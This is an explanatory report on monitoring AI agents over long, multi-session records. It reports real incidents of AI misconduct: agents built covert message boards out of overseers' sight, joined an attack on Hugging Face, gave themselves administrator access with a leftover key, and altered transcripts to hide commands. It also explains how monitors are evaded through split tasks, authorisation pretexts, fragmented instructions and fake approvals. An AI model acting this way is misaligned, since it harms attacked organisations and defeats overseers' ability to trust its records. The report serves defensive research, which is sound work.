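In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code for espionage against roughly 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's software split the operation into technical tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". It gave these tasks to separate instances of Claude, which did 80% to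 90% of the hands-on work without access to the overall plan.

The operators kept the plan outside the model. The group's software tracked the state of each attack and combined results from many sessions. Claude also kept organised notes in files, which let the operators resume work after interruptions and hand it to each other.

The operation's sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. It didn't specify which signals led to the detection, but some would have existed only across many requests. For example, the operation sent several requests per second at its peak, a rate that can't be seen in any single request.

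Besides splitting up the work, the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. This explained tasks that would normally look suspicious by themselves, such as collecting passwords. A monitor that read every session would have had far more evidence, but it might not have been able to tell from the text alone whether the targets had agreed to a test.

The agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face created their own shared store. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found they could leave notes in an internal service that supplied software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way within a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

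OpenAI staff had seen some of this earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders who followed up an alert in late June found that agents were using the service as a message board, and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. More than a week later, incident response leaders still didn't realise that the message board existed or how much it mattered. Material could also outlast the agents that produced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test in which a model found a signing key left over from earlier agents' activity and used it to give itself administrator access.

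This case is weak evidence against monitoring agents one at a time, because OpenAI wasn't running its usual monitors on these evaluations. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, so a monitor that read each agent's reasoning separately could have caught many of them.

The incident casts some doubt on whether investigators can always rely on the record. Some agents developed ways to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they checked.

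### What checks on single actions still stop

Many chains of harmless-looking steps end in an action that is clearly harmful by itself, such as posting an access key in public. A check can stop that action without access to the earlier steps, as Anthropic's automatic check did with most of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment.

Limits on access can stop a harmful action even when it looks harmless, because they don't depend on recognising the harm. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's data illustrates this by accident. The model that generated it kept writing scenarios in which hijacked banking agents tried to forward information by email, but the simulated bank had no email tool. Their software rejected 2,160 of the hijacked banking trajectories, about nine-tenths of them because the agent called the missing tool.

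A check can also look up the facts when the agent acts. When Kwon gave the access agent an authoritative staff directory as well as the false memory, all three models tested stopped granting Alice too much access and still approved her legitimate requests. The agent didn't need to know where the false memory came from. This works only if the directory is correct and up to date.

If there is nothing to look up, the software can label each memory with its origin and require the user to confirm any action that relies on outside information. With this rule, none of Motwani's planted items succeeded against five of the six models. Against Llama, 4.7% succeeded, all because the simulated user approved a bad request. But even with no attacker, the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user fell by 3 to 14 percentage points, to 86%.

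Access limits stop only the routes they cover. In early July, after the agents' activity brought down the package service, OpenAI revoked their shared password and restricted the requests they could make. Two days later, agents were exchanging notes through the service again, this time by writing them into folder names.

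## Does reading the whole trajectory solve the problem?

Reading the whole trajectory solves only part of the problem. It lets a monitor see all the written steps that are connected, but the monitor still has to pick them out from the rest, and language models get worse at this as the trajectory grows. In several experiments, monitors that select or combine evidence before reaching a verdict did better than monitors that read everything at once. The table shows three such designs.

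| Design | What happens when a new step arrives | Basis of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Running evidence score | The monitor scores the step and updates a total | The total |
| Bounded memory | The monitor updates a short store of suspicious material | The contents of the store |
| Clustering across users | The monitor files the step with similar ones from other accounts | The step and the most suspicious entries filed with it |

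### Adding up weak evidence

If a single-step monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, a harmless 100-step task has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising the threshold for flagging a step would lower that figure, but the monitor would no longer flag any step that is only slightly suspicious.

A running score combines the weak evidence from those steps. Suppose each of 20 steps is 1.2 times as likely in a harmful task as in a harmless one. No single step would justify an alarm, but if the steps are independent, the whole sequence is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as likely in a harmful task.

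Whether 38 to 1 is enough depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2026) gives a standard rule, which is to raise an alarm when the accumulated evidence reaches 1/α. The chance of ever raising a false alarm in a harmless task is then at most α, however long the task runs. A 5% limit requires evidence of 20 to 1, which the 20 steps exceed, but a 1% limit requires 100 to 1, which would take 26 such steps. The base rate also matters, because if one task in 1,000 is harmful, evidence of 38 to 1 raises the probability of harm to only about 4%. That might justify a closer look but not shutting the agent down.

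A simple product also has trouble with an agent that behaves well for a long time first. If 100 harmless steps each multiply the ratio by 0.9, it falls to about 0.00003, and the 20 suspicious steps bring it back up to only 0.001. The *CUSUM* rule (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the rule to find the point at which a model's reasoning turns from uncertain to confident. For monitoring, let f₁(xᵢ) be the probability of step i in a harmful stretch of work and f₀(xᵢ) its probability in harmless work. Then

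Zᵢ = ln(f₁(xᵢ) / f₀(xᵢ))

S₀ = 0, Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ)

and the monitor raises an alarm when Sᵢ reaches a threshold h. In the example, the score stays at zero through the 100 harmless steps and then climbs by 0.182 per suspicious step, reaching 3.65 after 20.

But a CUSUM monitor that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm. On average, it runs for at least eʰ harmless steps first, where h is the threshold. A threshold of 3.65 therefore guarantees an average of only 38 steps, although the true average is usually longer. To guarantee an average of 10,000 steps, the threshold has to be 9.21, and the monitor would take 51 suspicious steps to reach it.

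Under ideal conditions, no method can do much better than CUSUM. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that every detector has a minimum delay for a given rate of false alarms, and that CUSUM approaches this minimum. But the usual form of this result assumes that the steps are independent and that the monitor knows the probability distributions before and after the change.

An agent's steps aren't independent, and *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites evidence that language models' errors are correlated. If one harmless quirk of a project makes all 20 steps look slightly odd, together they count as one piece of evidence, worth 1.2 to 1. If the steps instead fall into four groups of five, each with its own shared cause, the total is 1.2⁴, or about 2 to 1. Correlation also changes the false-alarm figure. If the monitor's errors always occurred together, only 1% of harmless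 tasks would have any false alarms, but each of those tasks would have 100.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in the distribution of each observation given the earlier ones. If f₁ and f₀ are conditional on all earlier steps, the scores add up exactly to the evidence in the whole record, with no double counting. Estimating those probabilities is the hard part because it requires a good model of how ordinary work unfolds.

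The difference is largest for a split secret. In the two-share example, each share is equally likely whether or not the agent plans sabotage, so each separate score is ln 1 = 0, and the scores add up to zero for any number of shares. A monitor that knew the scheme and scored the second share given the first could immediately tell whether the agent plans sabotage, because the two shares always match when the agent is harmless.

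A running score can take very little compute. The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to measures of how surprising an agent's behaviour is. It takes about 200 microseconds per step and makes no calls to a language model. Training it to recognise normal work took 1.7 seconds and used only successful runs. However, it is designed to detect agents that are failing at their tasks, and an agent that does harm competently might not look surprising.

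### Missing a dangerous action in a long record

In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger tested how well language models find a dangerous action in a long coding transcript. In one set of transcripts, an agent maliciously disables a firewall. In another, they added a line to one of the agent's real commands, either to send the user's data to an outside address or to download and run a script. They adjusted the prompts until each model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

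Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the firewall attacks 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless work came first. Attacks in the middle of a transcript were the hardest to find. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the attack and 100,000 after it, detection fell to 5% for a model that didn't reason before answering. Opus 4.6 did much better when allowed to reason at length. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

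*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that 18 models became less reliable as inputs got longer, even on very simple tasks such as copying out a series of repeated words. The weakness therefore isn't limited to monitoring.

Martin and Roger used only short attacks. Their monitors could detect the added commands when the transcript stopped right after them, so the later text made the monitors worse at finding harm that a single-step monitor could have caught. This is a good reason to run a single-step monitor alongside one that reads the whole record. Martin and Roger didn't test attacks spread across a whole transcript, but they expect those to be even harder to detect.

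They tried several remedies:

- Running the monitor at several points in the transcript helped, because some checks then came soon after the attack.
- Reminding the monitor what to look for after every tool call helped with the added commands but not with the firewall attacks.
- Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on added commands helped it find more of the same kind, but brought no significant improvement on the firewall attacks.

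Until there is a better remedy, an agent that can't quite evade its monitor could improve its chances just by waiting. *Classifier Context Rot* also warns that tests on short transcripts probably overestimate how well monitors work.

### Attacks spread across sessions

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a reader of the full record with one that keeps a bounded memory. The test, CSTM-Bench, was released in April 2026 and has two versions of 54 scenarios each. In each version, 26 scenarios contain an attack spread over many sessions, 14 contain ordinary work, and 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack. Each scenario has a policy for the agent, such as a ban on sending internal data to outside addresses.

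Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the verdict in all three of the monitors tested:

- A *per-session judge* reads each session separately and flags the scenario if any session looks like a violation.
- A *full-log reader* reads every incoming message from all the sessions in one call.
- A *memory reader* reads from a store of at most 50 items. As messages arrive, a ranking program keeps the most surprising ones and merges similar ones.

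In the first version of the test, the judge could find at least one suspicious session in every attack. For the second version, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote each suspicious session until the judge accepted it or six attempts had failed. The rewrites typically presented the work as authorised, for example as a scheduled test, but had to leave web addresses, file paths and tool names unchanged. The judge accepted rewrites of 90 of the 113 suspicious sessions.

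| Monitor | Attacks caught, original (of 26) | Attacks caught, rewritten (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary work (of 14) | False alarms, lookalikes (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full-log reader | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Memory reader | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The judge was bound to catch fewer attacks, since each one was rewritten until the judge missed it or the attempts ran out. The full-log reader's decline is more surprising, because it could see all the preserved addresses and file names. It caught only five of the 12 attacks that the judge now missed, and it missed six that the judge still caught. In each of those six, at least one session still looked bad by itself, but the reader apparently gave it little weight among dozens of sessions of seemingly authorised work. The longest log filled only 15% of the model's context window, so lack of space wasn't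 the reason.

Together, the judge and the full-log reader caught 19 of the rewritten attacks, as many as the memory reader caught alone. But their combined alarms would also have flagged at least nine of the 14 lookalikes, while the memory reader flagged three.

It isn't clear that the memory reader did better because it discarded messages. The attack scenarios in the original version have only 22 to 40 messages each, so a 50-item store could have held nearly everything. Merging and reordering the messages may have helped more than discarding any, and the memory reader's model also had different instructions.

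The numbers are also small. The memory reader and the full-log reader disagreed on eight of the rewritten attacks, of which the memory reader caught seven and the full-log reader caught one. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Azarafrooz cautions that the results indicate a direction and are not precise measurements. All the attacks are synthetic, Claude models did both the rewriting and the judging, and nobody had tuned the prompts. Azarafrooz is the paper's only author and works at Intrinsec AI, a security firm.

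Azarafrooz also argues that monitors should read incoming requests instead of logs. If the attacker's goal shapes the request, the request shapes the agent's actions, and those actions shape the log, then by the data processing inequality the log can't contain more information about the goal than the request does. The argument holds when the harm starts with a user's request, but if the agent misbehaves on its own, its user's requests may contain no sign of it.

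### Comparing requests from different accounts

An attacker can also spread an attack over several accounts, so that no single account's history contains all of it. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, published in May 2026, Brown and colleagues built such an attack and a monitor to catch it.

In the attack, a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, supervises several GPT-5.2 agents. It divides a hacking exercise into jobs that sound like ordinary engineering, such as listing a program's text strings or decompiling a file, and gives each job to an agent with a fresh context. Alone, the supervisor solved none of the exercises, but with the agents it solved 37% to 40%. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught only 20% of these attacks. It caught nearly all attacks that split the work within one conversation.

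The new monitor handles each request as follows:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and its context, and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. A separate model turns the request and its context into a vector, so that similar work gets similar vectors.
3. The monitor compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster of requests. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster. Otherwise, it adds the request to the nearest one and updates that cluster's centre.
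4. It stores the request and its score in the cluster and removes duplicates.
5. If the request has a high score, or the cluster has collected enough suspicious requests from other sessions, a second language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.
6. In all other cases, the monitor allows the request.

Comparing a request with a few cluster centres takes much less work than comparing it with every stored transcript. Only the fifth operation uses the extra language model, so about 99% of requests had almost the same delay as with the standard monitor, and the rest had to wait for the extra model.

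Brown and colleagues mixed the attacks into ordinary coding and web-browsing traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | New monitor: recall | New monitor: false positives | Standard monitor: recall | Standard monitor: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | 65.8% | 1.47% | 55% | 1.47% |
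| 100, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. In these figures, recall clearly falls at the lower false positive rate, but the new monitor still leads by about 11 percentage points. It also caught attacks sooner. With a hundred times as much harmless traffic, the 99th percentile of harmful turns before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4, partly because the calculation counts a missed attack at its full length.

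The false positives would be a serious problem in practice. In a test stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.47% means refusing something in about 400 harmless conversations. Real traffic probably contains a much smaller share of attacks, so an even larger majority of the affected users would be innocent.

Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could spread an attack across neighbouring clusters, so the final version checks several related clusters instead of one. The monitor also caught ordinary *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, because attackers tried variants of the same prompt from different accounts.

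The monitor was more likely to flag a harmful request when it was also given related activity from other sessions. More text from the same conversation helped only up to about 8,000 tokens. At least for this monitor, evidence from other accounts was more useful than a longer history of the same account.

### A memory trained to keep what matters

ShadowMem, a system from Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, keeps a written security summary of a single task. A *memory manager* updates the summary after each step, and a *judge* then decides whether the next action may run:

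mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

dₜ = J(aₜ | mₜ)

Here mₜ is the summary, sₜ₋₁ is the last completed step, aₜ is the proposed action and dₜ is the decision. The judge reads the summary instead of the record, which avoids the repeated reading that makes prefix monitors use a lot of compute.

One of their examples closely resembles the office example. An agent finds a confidential strategy document, looks up an outside contact, and prepares to email the document to them. The summary records that the document is confidential, then that the contact works for another company. The judge allows the first two actions and blocks the email.

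A single small model, Qwen3-4B, fills both roles after reinforcement learning. The table shows its results against chains of tool calls made by an agent based on GPT-5.1, where each call looks harmless on its own.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | – |
| Judge with full record, untrained | 62.5% | 79.2% | 12,900 |
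| Judge with full record, trained | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Judge with summary, untrained | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| Judge with summary, trained | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

Without training, the version with a summary blocked everything. With training, it beat the trained judge that read the full record. However, the attack figures are all multiples of 1/24, so the difference is probably two attacks against four. The improvement on harmless tasks is also useful, because a defence that blocks a fifth of ordinary work would be hard to use.

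ShadowMem did even better against instructions planted in tool results over several turns. These attacks succeeded at least 92.9% of the time against three undefended agents, but never succeeded when the agents used ShadowMem. The agents still completed nearly as many harmless tasks as they did without it. Some of the same researchers had developed this attack for AgentLAB, and they trained ShadowMem on other examples of it.

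The tests are short for a defence against long attacks. The tool-chaining attacks averaged 3.4 turns and never exceeded 24. The training also does little to reward the manager for keeping information for long. The manager receives a reward for every correct later decision, but that reward is multiplied by γ for each step in between. With γ = 0.25, the reward for a note that matters ten steps later is about a millionth of what it would be if the note mattered immediately. Setting γ to 0.99 would reward longer memory, but it doubled the attackers' success rate in these experiments. It is unclear whether ShadowMem would still have the line about delta's audit log 37 steps later.

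### Monitors trained on long records

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested monitors on much longer tasks. *AgentDoG2* (2026), released in November, introduces a benchmark called ATBench-Pro. Its 1,000 records average 49 tool calls and 57,500 tokens, whereas the older benchmarks the paper lists average 1.5 to 7 tool calls. In many records, a late action is unsafe only because of something much earlier, such as a permission that has expired.

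The laboratory trained small whole-trajectory monitors, also called AgentDoG2, and reported their accuracy and F1 score on unsafe records. A monitor that catches none of the unsafe records is still right 59.9% of the time, so about 40% of the records are unsafe. The last two columns are estimates calculated from that share and the published scores.

| Monitor | Accuracy | F1 | Recall (estimate) | False positive rate (estimate) |
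|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62.7% | 67.8% | 98% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.2% | 79.2% | 85% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 | 83.4% | 75.1% | 62% | 3% |
| AgentDoG2, 8 billion parameters | 81.0% | 71.8% | 60% | 5% |
| AgentDoG2, 2 billion parameters | 78.3% | 69.4% | 61% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 59.9% | 0% | 0% | About 0% |

Every monitor in the table had the complete record, and none came close to solving the problem. GPT-6.1-Sol caught nearly all the unsafe records, but mainly by flagging most records. The AgentDoG2 models missed about four unsafe records in ten. They did well for their size, but two larger general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, had higher accuracy and F1 scores. Both the length of the records and the new kinds of risk in ATBench-Pro contribute to these errors. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had a higher F1 score on ATBench-Pro than on ATBench, whose records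 average only three tool calls.

The laboratory also trained prefix monitors, called AgentDoG-Step, which judge an action before it runs. The 4-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 score of 87.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 85.4% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. ATBench-Pro was not one of the three, so the scores don't show that prefix monitoring works better on long records.

Small error rates per step still add up. On one of the three benchmarks, AgentDoG-Step wrongly flagged about 4% of safe steps. At that rate, 49 independent checks would have an 86% chance of producing at least one wrongful block. The rate in everyday work is probably lower, because steps in a safety benchmark tend to be harder to judge.

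### Delay, cost and privacy

A review within 30 minutes of completion, like OpenAI's for its internal coding agents, is soon enough to revoke an agent's access or start an investigation. But an attacker who sends two requests per second from new sessions could send 3,600 more requests in that time.

A prefix monitor removes this delay, but it has to reread the early steps at every check. Running it only before every tenth action cuts the reading by about 90%, but up to nine actions can then run before the monitor checks them.

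A bounded memory is shorter, but it benefits less from prefix caching. If its contents change order, the server has to reprocess everything after the first change. In CSTM-Bench, on average, only 44% of the memory stayed in place from one check to the next.

Faster models also help less with long records. One version of AgentDoG gives its verdict in a single pass, without writing an explanation. This made it 104 to 185 times faster than its predecessors on records averaging 4,000 tokens, but only 4 to 21 times faster on the longer records in ATBench-Pro, probably because reading the record takes most of the time. It still took between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds per record.

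Monitoring across accounts also reduces privacy. To connect Monday's request with one from another account on Tuesday, a company has to store Monday's request, or at least a vector and a summary of it, before it knows whether either request is harmful. Most of what it stores will come from innocent people. A company that deletes its data after a week can't use this method to connect steps two weeks apart.

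The second language model in Brown and colleagues' design also reads text from several customers at once. If it refuses a request because of what other customers wrote, the company can't fully explain the refusal without revealing something about them. ShadowMem's summary raises fewer of these problems because it covers one task and the monitor can delete it afterwards, but ShadowMem can't catch an attack that uses several accounts.

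### When the record misleads the monitor

The more a monitor reads, the more chances an attacker has to influence it. Some CSTM-Bench attacks split an instruction to the monitor into harmless-looking fragments and put one in each session. The fragments form the instruction only when joined, so it reaches a monitor that reads the full log but not one that inspects a single step at a time.

The people who attacked Brown and colleagues' monitor wrote fake approvals and fake monitor verdicts into their requests, hoping that the second language model would treat them as real. The monitor detected this in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%.

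Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on ShadowMem. Before training, the memory manager copied false statements into its summary, including a claim that the security team had already approved the action. After training, it usually recorded such statements as warning signs. When attackers targeted both the manager and the judge, their success rate rose only from 8.3% to 12.5%.

A stronger attacker succeeded more often, in 25% of attempts. It was an AI coding agent that could read ShadowMem's summary and its reasons for each refusal, then rewrite the user's request. In one case, where the goal was to delete a confidential document, the rewritten request explained in advance every fact that the summary would record. It said the document was an outdated export, the approved copy was stored elsewhere, and the colleagues' access was a leftover. ShadowMem accepted this story because nothing in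 the record contradicted it.

The same attacker never succeeded when it could only plant text in tool results, because the user's original request still showed what the agent was supposed to do. A monitor can therefore use one part of the record to check another, but only if the attacker doesn't control both. If the user is the attacker, the monitor needs a source outside the record, such as a list of who has approved what.

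### What more text can't add

Some computation never appears in the text, so a text-only monitor can't read it, even if it has the whole record. Suppose two server agents produce exactly the same 40 steps, but one chose the server delta because it keeps no audit log, and the other chose it at random. The monitor gets the same input in both cases, so it can't distinguish them, even with a better model or a larger memory.

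Repeated behaviour can still reveal a reason that the agent never writes down. An agent that picks among five servers at random will choose delta one time in five, while an agent that is avoiding audit logs will choose it every time. One suspicious script on delta favours the second explanation by only 5 to 1, but ten in a row favour it by nearly 10 million to 1. A monitor that tracked which server ran each script could detect this pattern without reading any reasoning.

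## Can unwritten links between steps be detected or cut off?

Unwritten links between steps sometimes leave traces in later text or in hidden states. Researchers can find these traces, though mostly in artificial tests. Developers can also cut some links, or force them through a channel that software can check. None of these methods would reliably reveal why the server agent chose delta.

### How often models leave out an influence

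*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often models fail to mention something that affected them. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints of six kinds, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the visible answer for keywords related to the hint, such as "professor".

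| Where a keyword appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A monitor that reads only answers would find no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. If it also reads the reasoning, that share falls to 11.8%. The rate depends heavily on the hint. Models failed to mention the professor in 2.4% of cases and a visual pattern in 38% (in a small sample of 186 cases).

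The 11.8% figure is rough. It may be too high, because a keyword search misses paraphrases and Young counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, including any the model would have given without it. It may also be too low, because some of the keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", often appear in reasoning unrelated to any hint.

### Looking for missing steps

If a model works something out without writing it down, its next sentence may seem not to follow from the previous ones. Ivanova, Wong and colleagues tested whether a small trusted model, QwQ-32B, could detect such gaps by trying to predict each next step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning while solving programming problems, sometimes with instructions to plant a backdoor in the code. The researchers then created gaps by deleting either random pieces of the reasoning or the parts about the backdoor.

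They scored the predictions in two ways. One was perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 5 means that the predictor was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely tokens. For the other score, the predictor wrote the next sentence itself, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether it captured the main point of the real one.

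Predicting whole sentences worked much better. It separated intact honest reasoning from reasoning with random deletions almost perfectly. On the test most like real concealment, detecting reasoning with the backdoor parts removed, it reached an *AUC* of 0.925. (AUC is the chance that a random trace with a gap is rated more suspicious than a random trace without one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Perplexity did little better than chance on that test. It rose as the researchers deleted more, but individual traces varied so much that the groups overlapped.

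Both methods need a threshold, and Ivanova, Wong and colleagues picked theirs on a single kind of coding task, after seeing the results. They also tried asking another model, Qwen3-8B, whether a trace had skipped any steps. It flagged only 31% of traces with 20% of the reasoning deleted, compared with 13% of intact traces. It also flagged 52% of intact traces that openly discussed a backdoor, so it seems to have confused suspicious reasoning with incomplete reasoning.

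A reader of their post objected that deleted steps are a poor stand-in for steps a model chose to omit. A model that deliberately leaves something out of its reasoning could probably also make the rest look logical. Deleting text afterwards gives the model no chance to do this, so later sentences may refer to things that are no longer there. The reader suggested a harder test that gives the model a task easy enough to do without writing out steps, and a reason to hide how it did it.

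*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) used fine-tuning and prompts to create models with known faults in their reasoning, and its metrics could tell the faults apart. But a fault deliberately trained into a model may be easier to recognise than one that developed by itself.

The server example shows a more basic problem. The five servers are interchangeable, so a predictor would give "delta" a probability of about one in five whether the agent picked it at random or to avoid the audit log. With all other tokens equally predictable, one such choice in 500 tokens would raise perplexity by only about 0.3%. Many honest choices are just as arbitrary, so the lack of a stated reason is weak evidence that the agent is hiding one.

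The perplexity check could take very little extra compute. Many companies speed up a large model by having a small one draft its next tokens, and the check could use the probabilities the small model already computes. Ivanova, Wong and colleagues warn that this may fail if the small model learned from the large one, because it might then share the large model's habits and assign high probability to text that skips steps.

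### Reading hidden states

Activation probes look for information in the hidden states themselves. A simple probe multiplies the hidden state of one token, often the last, by a learned vector and turns the result into a probability. An *attention probe* reads the whole sequence. It computes

αₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

p = σ(w · Σₜ αₜ hₜ + b),

where hₜ is the hidden state of token t at a chosen layer, σ converts any number into a probability, and training sets q, w and b. The weights αₜ let the probe concentrate on the few tokens that matter, wherever they are.

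Even a probe that reads only step 40 isn't really a single-step monitor, because the hidden states at step 40 draw on earlier steps through the cache. This access to earlier steps is an advantage for oversight, but Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues warn that it can spoil an experiment. If researchers hide the start of a trace and ask what was in it, a probe can often recover the answer from later hidden states, while a monitor that reads the remaining text can't.

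In 2026, they compared probes with other methods on nine tasks that are hard to solve by reading the chain of thought. The other methods were a monitor based on GPT-5.2 and *TF-IDF*, a simple statistic that gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in others. For seven of the tasks, the main score was

score = (share of positive cases found) × (share of negative cases correctly passed).

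Guessing at random scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero. The researchers also tested every method on data unlike its training data, since a detector that works only on familiar examples has little practical use.

Probes or word statistics beat the GPT-5.2 monitor on six of the nine tasks. One task was to predict whether Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning. To find the right answers, the researchers let the model continue 50 times from the same point. All the probes had an AUC above 0.90 on unfamiliar data. The GPT-5.2 monitors did worse than chance because they answered yes at least 93% of the time, although the right answer was yes only half the time. Probes or word statistics were also much better at predicting whether Gemma 3 27B would use a command to delete itself after users had repeatedly told it that its answers were wrong.

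TF-IDF reads only text, and it was among the best methods on average, so at least some of the information that GPT-5.2 missed was in the words. The results therefore don't establish that hidden states contain signals that the text lacks. The probes and TF-IDF had also learned from many labelled examples, whereas the GPT-5.2 monitor had a handful at most. This limits how far the results apply to unwritten links, because nobody has a large collection of real cases in which a model acted on a secret reason.

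The comparison also used only one monitor model, and Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues expect that a better combination of model and prompt exists. Most methods did little better than chance on one task, recognising reasoning that would lead to an unusual answer.

### Decoding reasoning from hidden states

A probe tests only for what someone chose to look for. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, instead tried to recover a whole line of reasoning without knowing what it was about. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet ("Paris" becomes "Cnevf"). The model still gave its answers in English.

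Their main tool was the *logit lens*. A model normally turns only its top layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a lower layer:

pˡ = softmax(W hˡ),

where hˡ is the hidden state after layer l and W is the matrix that the model uses at the top. The result shows which word the hidden state is closest to partway through the computation. Fang and Marks used it as follows:

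1. They ran the lens at layer 58 for every token of the encoded reasoning and took the most likely word.
2. They dropped repeated words and any word below a confidence threshold.
3. A small language model turned the remaining words into readable English.
4. A larger model compared this English with the true reasoning, which the researchers could get by undoing the cipher.

Each of the 50 test questions required two intermediate facts, such as who the first American woman in space was and which state she was born in. While the model wrote a word in cipher, its middle and later layers often represented the same word in English. The reconstructions captured much of the reasoning, and the confidence threshold improved them considerably.

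This is encouraging, but ROT-13 is an easy case. The model originally reasoned in English, and light fine-tuning on translated text may have left most of its internal language unchanged. Fang and Marks expect that a code developed during reinforcement learning could be more complex and might not correspond to English words at all. The method also needs access to the hidden states, which a company's customers and outside auditors usually don't have.

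Decoding information from a hidden state also doesn't show that the model used that information. Finding "audit logging off" in the hidden states at step 40 would be a strong clue that it influenced the agent's choice of delta, but the agent has read the configuration file, so the fact might be there even if it picked delta at random. To establish the link, investigators would have to change the hidden state and check whether the choice changes, as Kudo and colleagues did with small arithmetic problems.

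### Reading a trusted model's cache

Prevention could start with the cache, since that is how a model reaches back to step 3 without writing anything in between. In October 2025, Schulz proposed *trusted KV caching* in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. The method uses two copies of a model. One is the trusted copy, which developers freeze before reinforcement learning. The other continues to learn and writes all the text, but has to read from a cache that the trusted copy computes:

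Ordinary cache: K = g(x₁, …, xₜ ; θ)

Trusted cache: K₀ = g(x₁, …, xₜ ; θ₀)

Here x₁, …, xₜ are the tokens so far, θ is the current weights and θ₀ is the frozen weights.

The aim is to stop training from giving words a private meaning. Fang and Marks mention reports that GPT-5 used "marinade" in its reasoning for no clear reason. Suppose a model had learned to use "marinade" to mean a plan for sabotage. With an ordinary cache, the model could work out the plan while processing that word and store the result for later. The trusted copy never learned the code, so the entry it stores for "marinade" would reflect the word's ordinary cooking meaning.

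The learning model could still recognise "marinade" in the trusted cache and translate the word again each time it needed the meaning. Schulz acknowledges this loophole and expects the method only to make private codes much harder to develop. The two copies start out identical, so the method shouldn't reduce performance at the beginning of training. Running the second copy takes extra computing power, but the two can run at the same time.

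Schulz presented the method without testing it, and no test appears to have been published since. Even if trusted KV caching works as intended, it wouldn't break the link in the server example, because it restricts what the cache can store but not how far back a model can read. The line "host delta: audit logging off" is plain English, so the trusted copy would store its ordinary meaning, and the learning model could still look it up at step 40.

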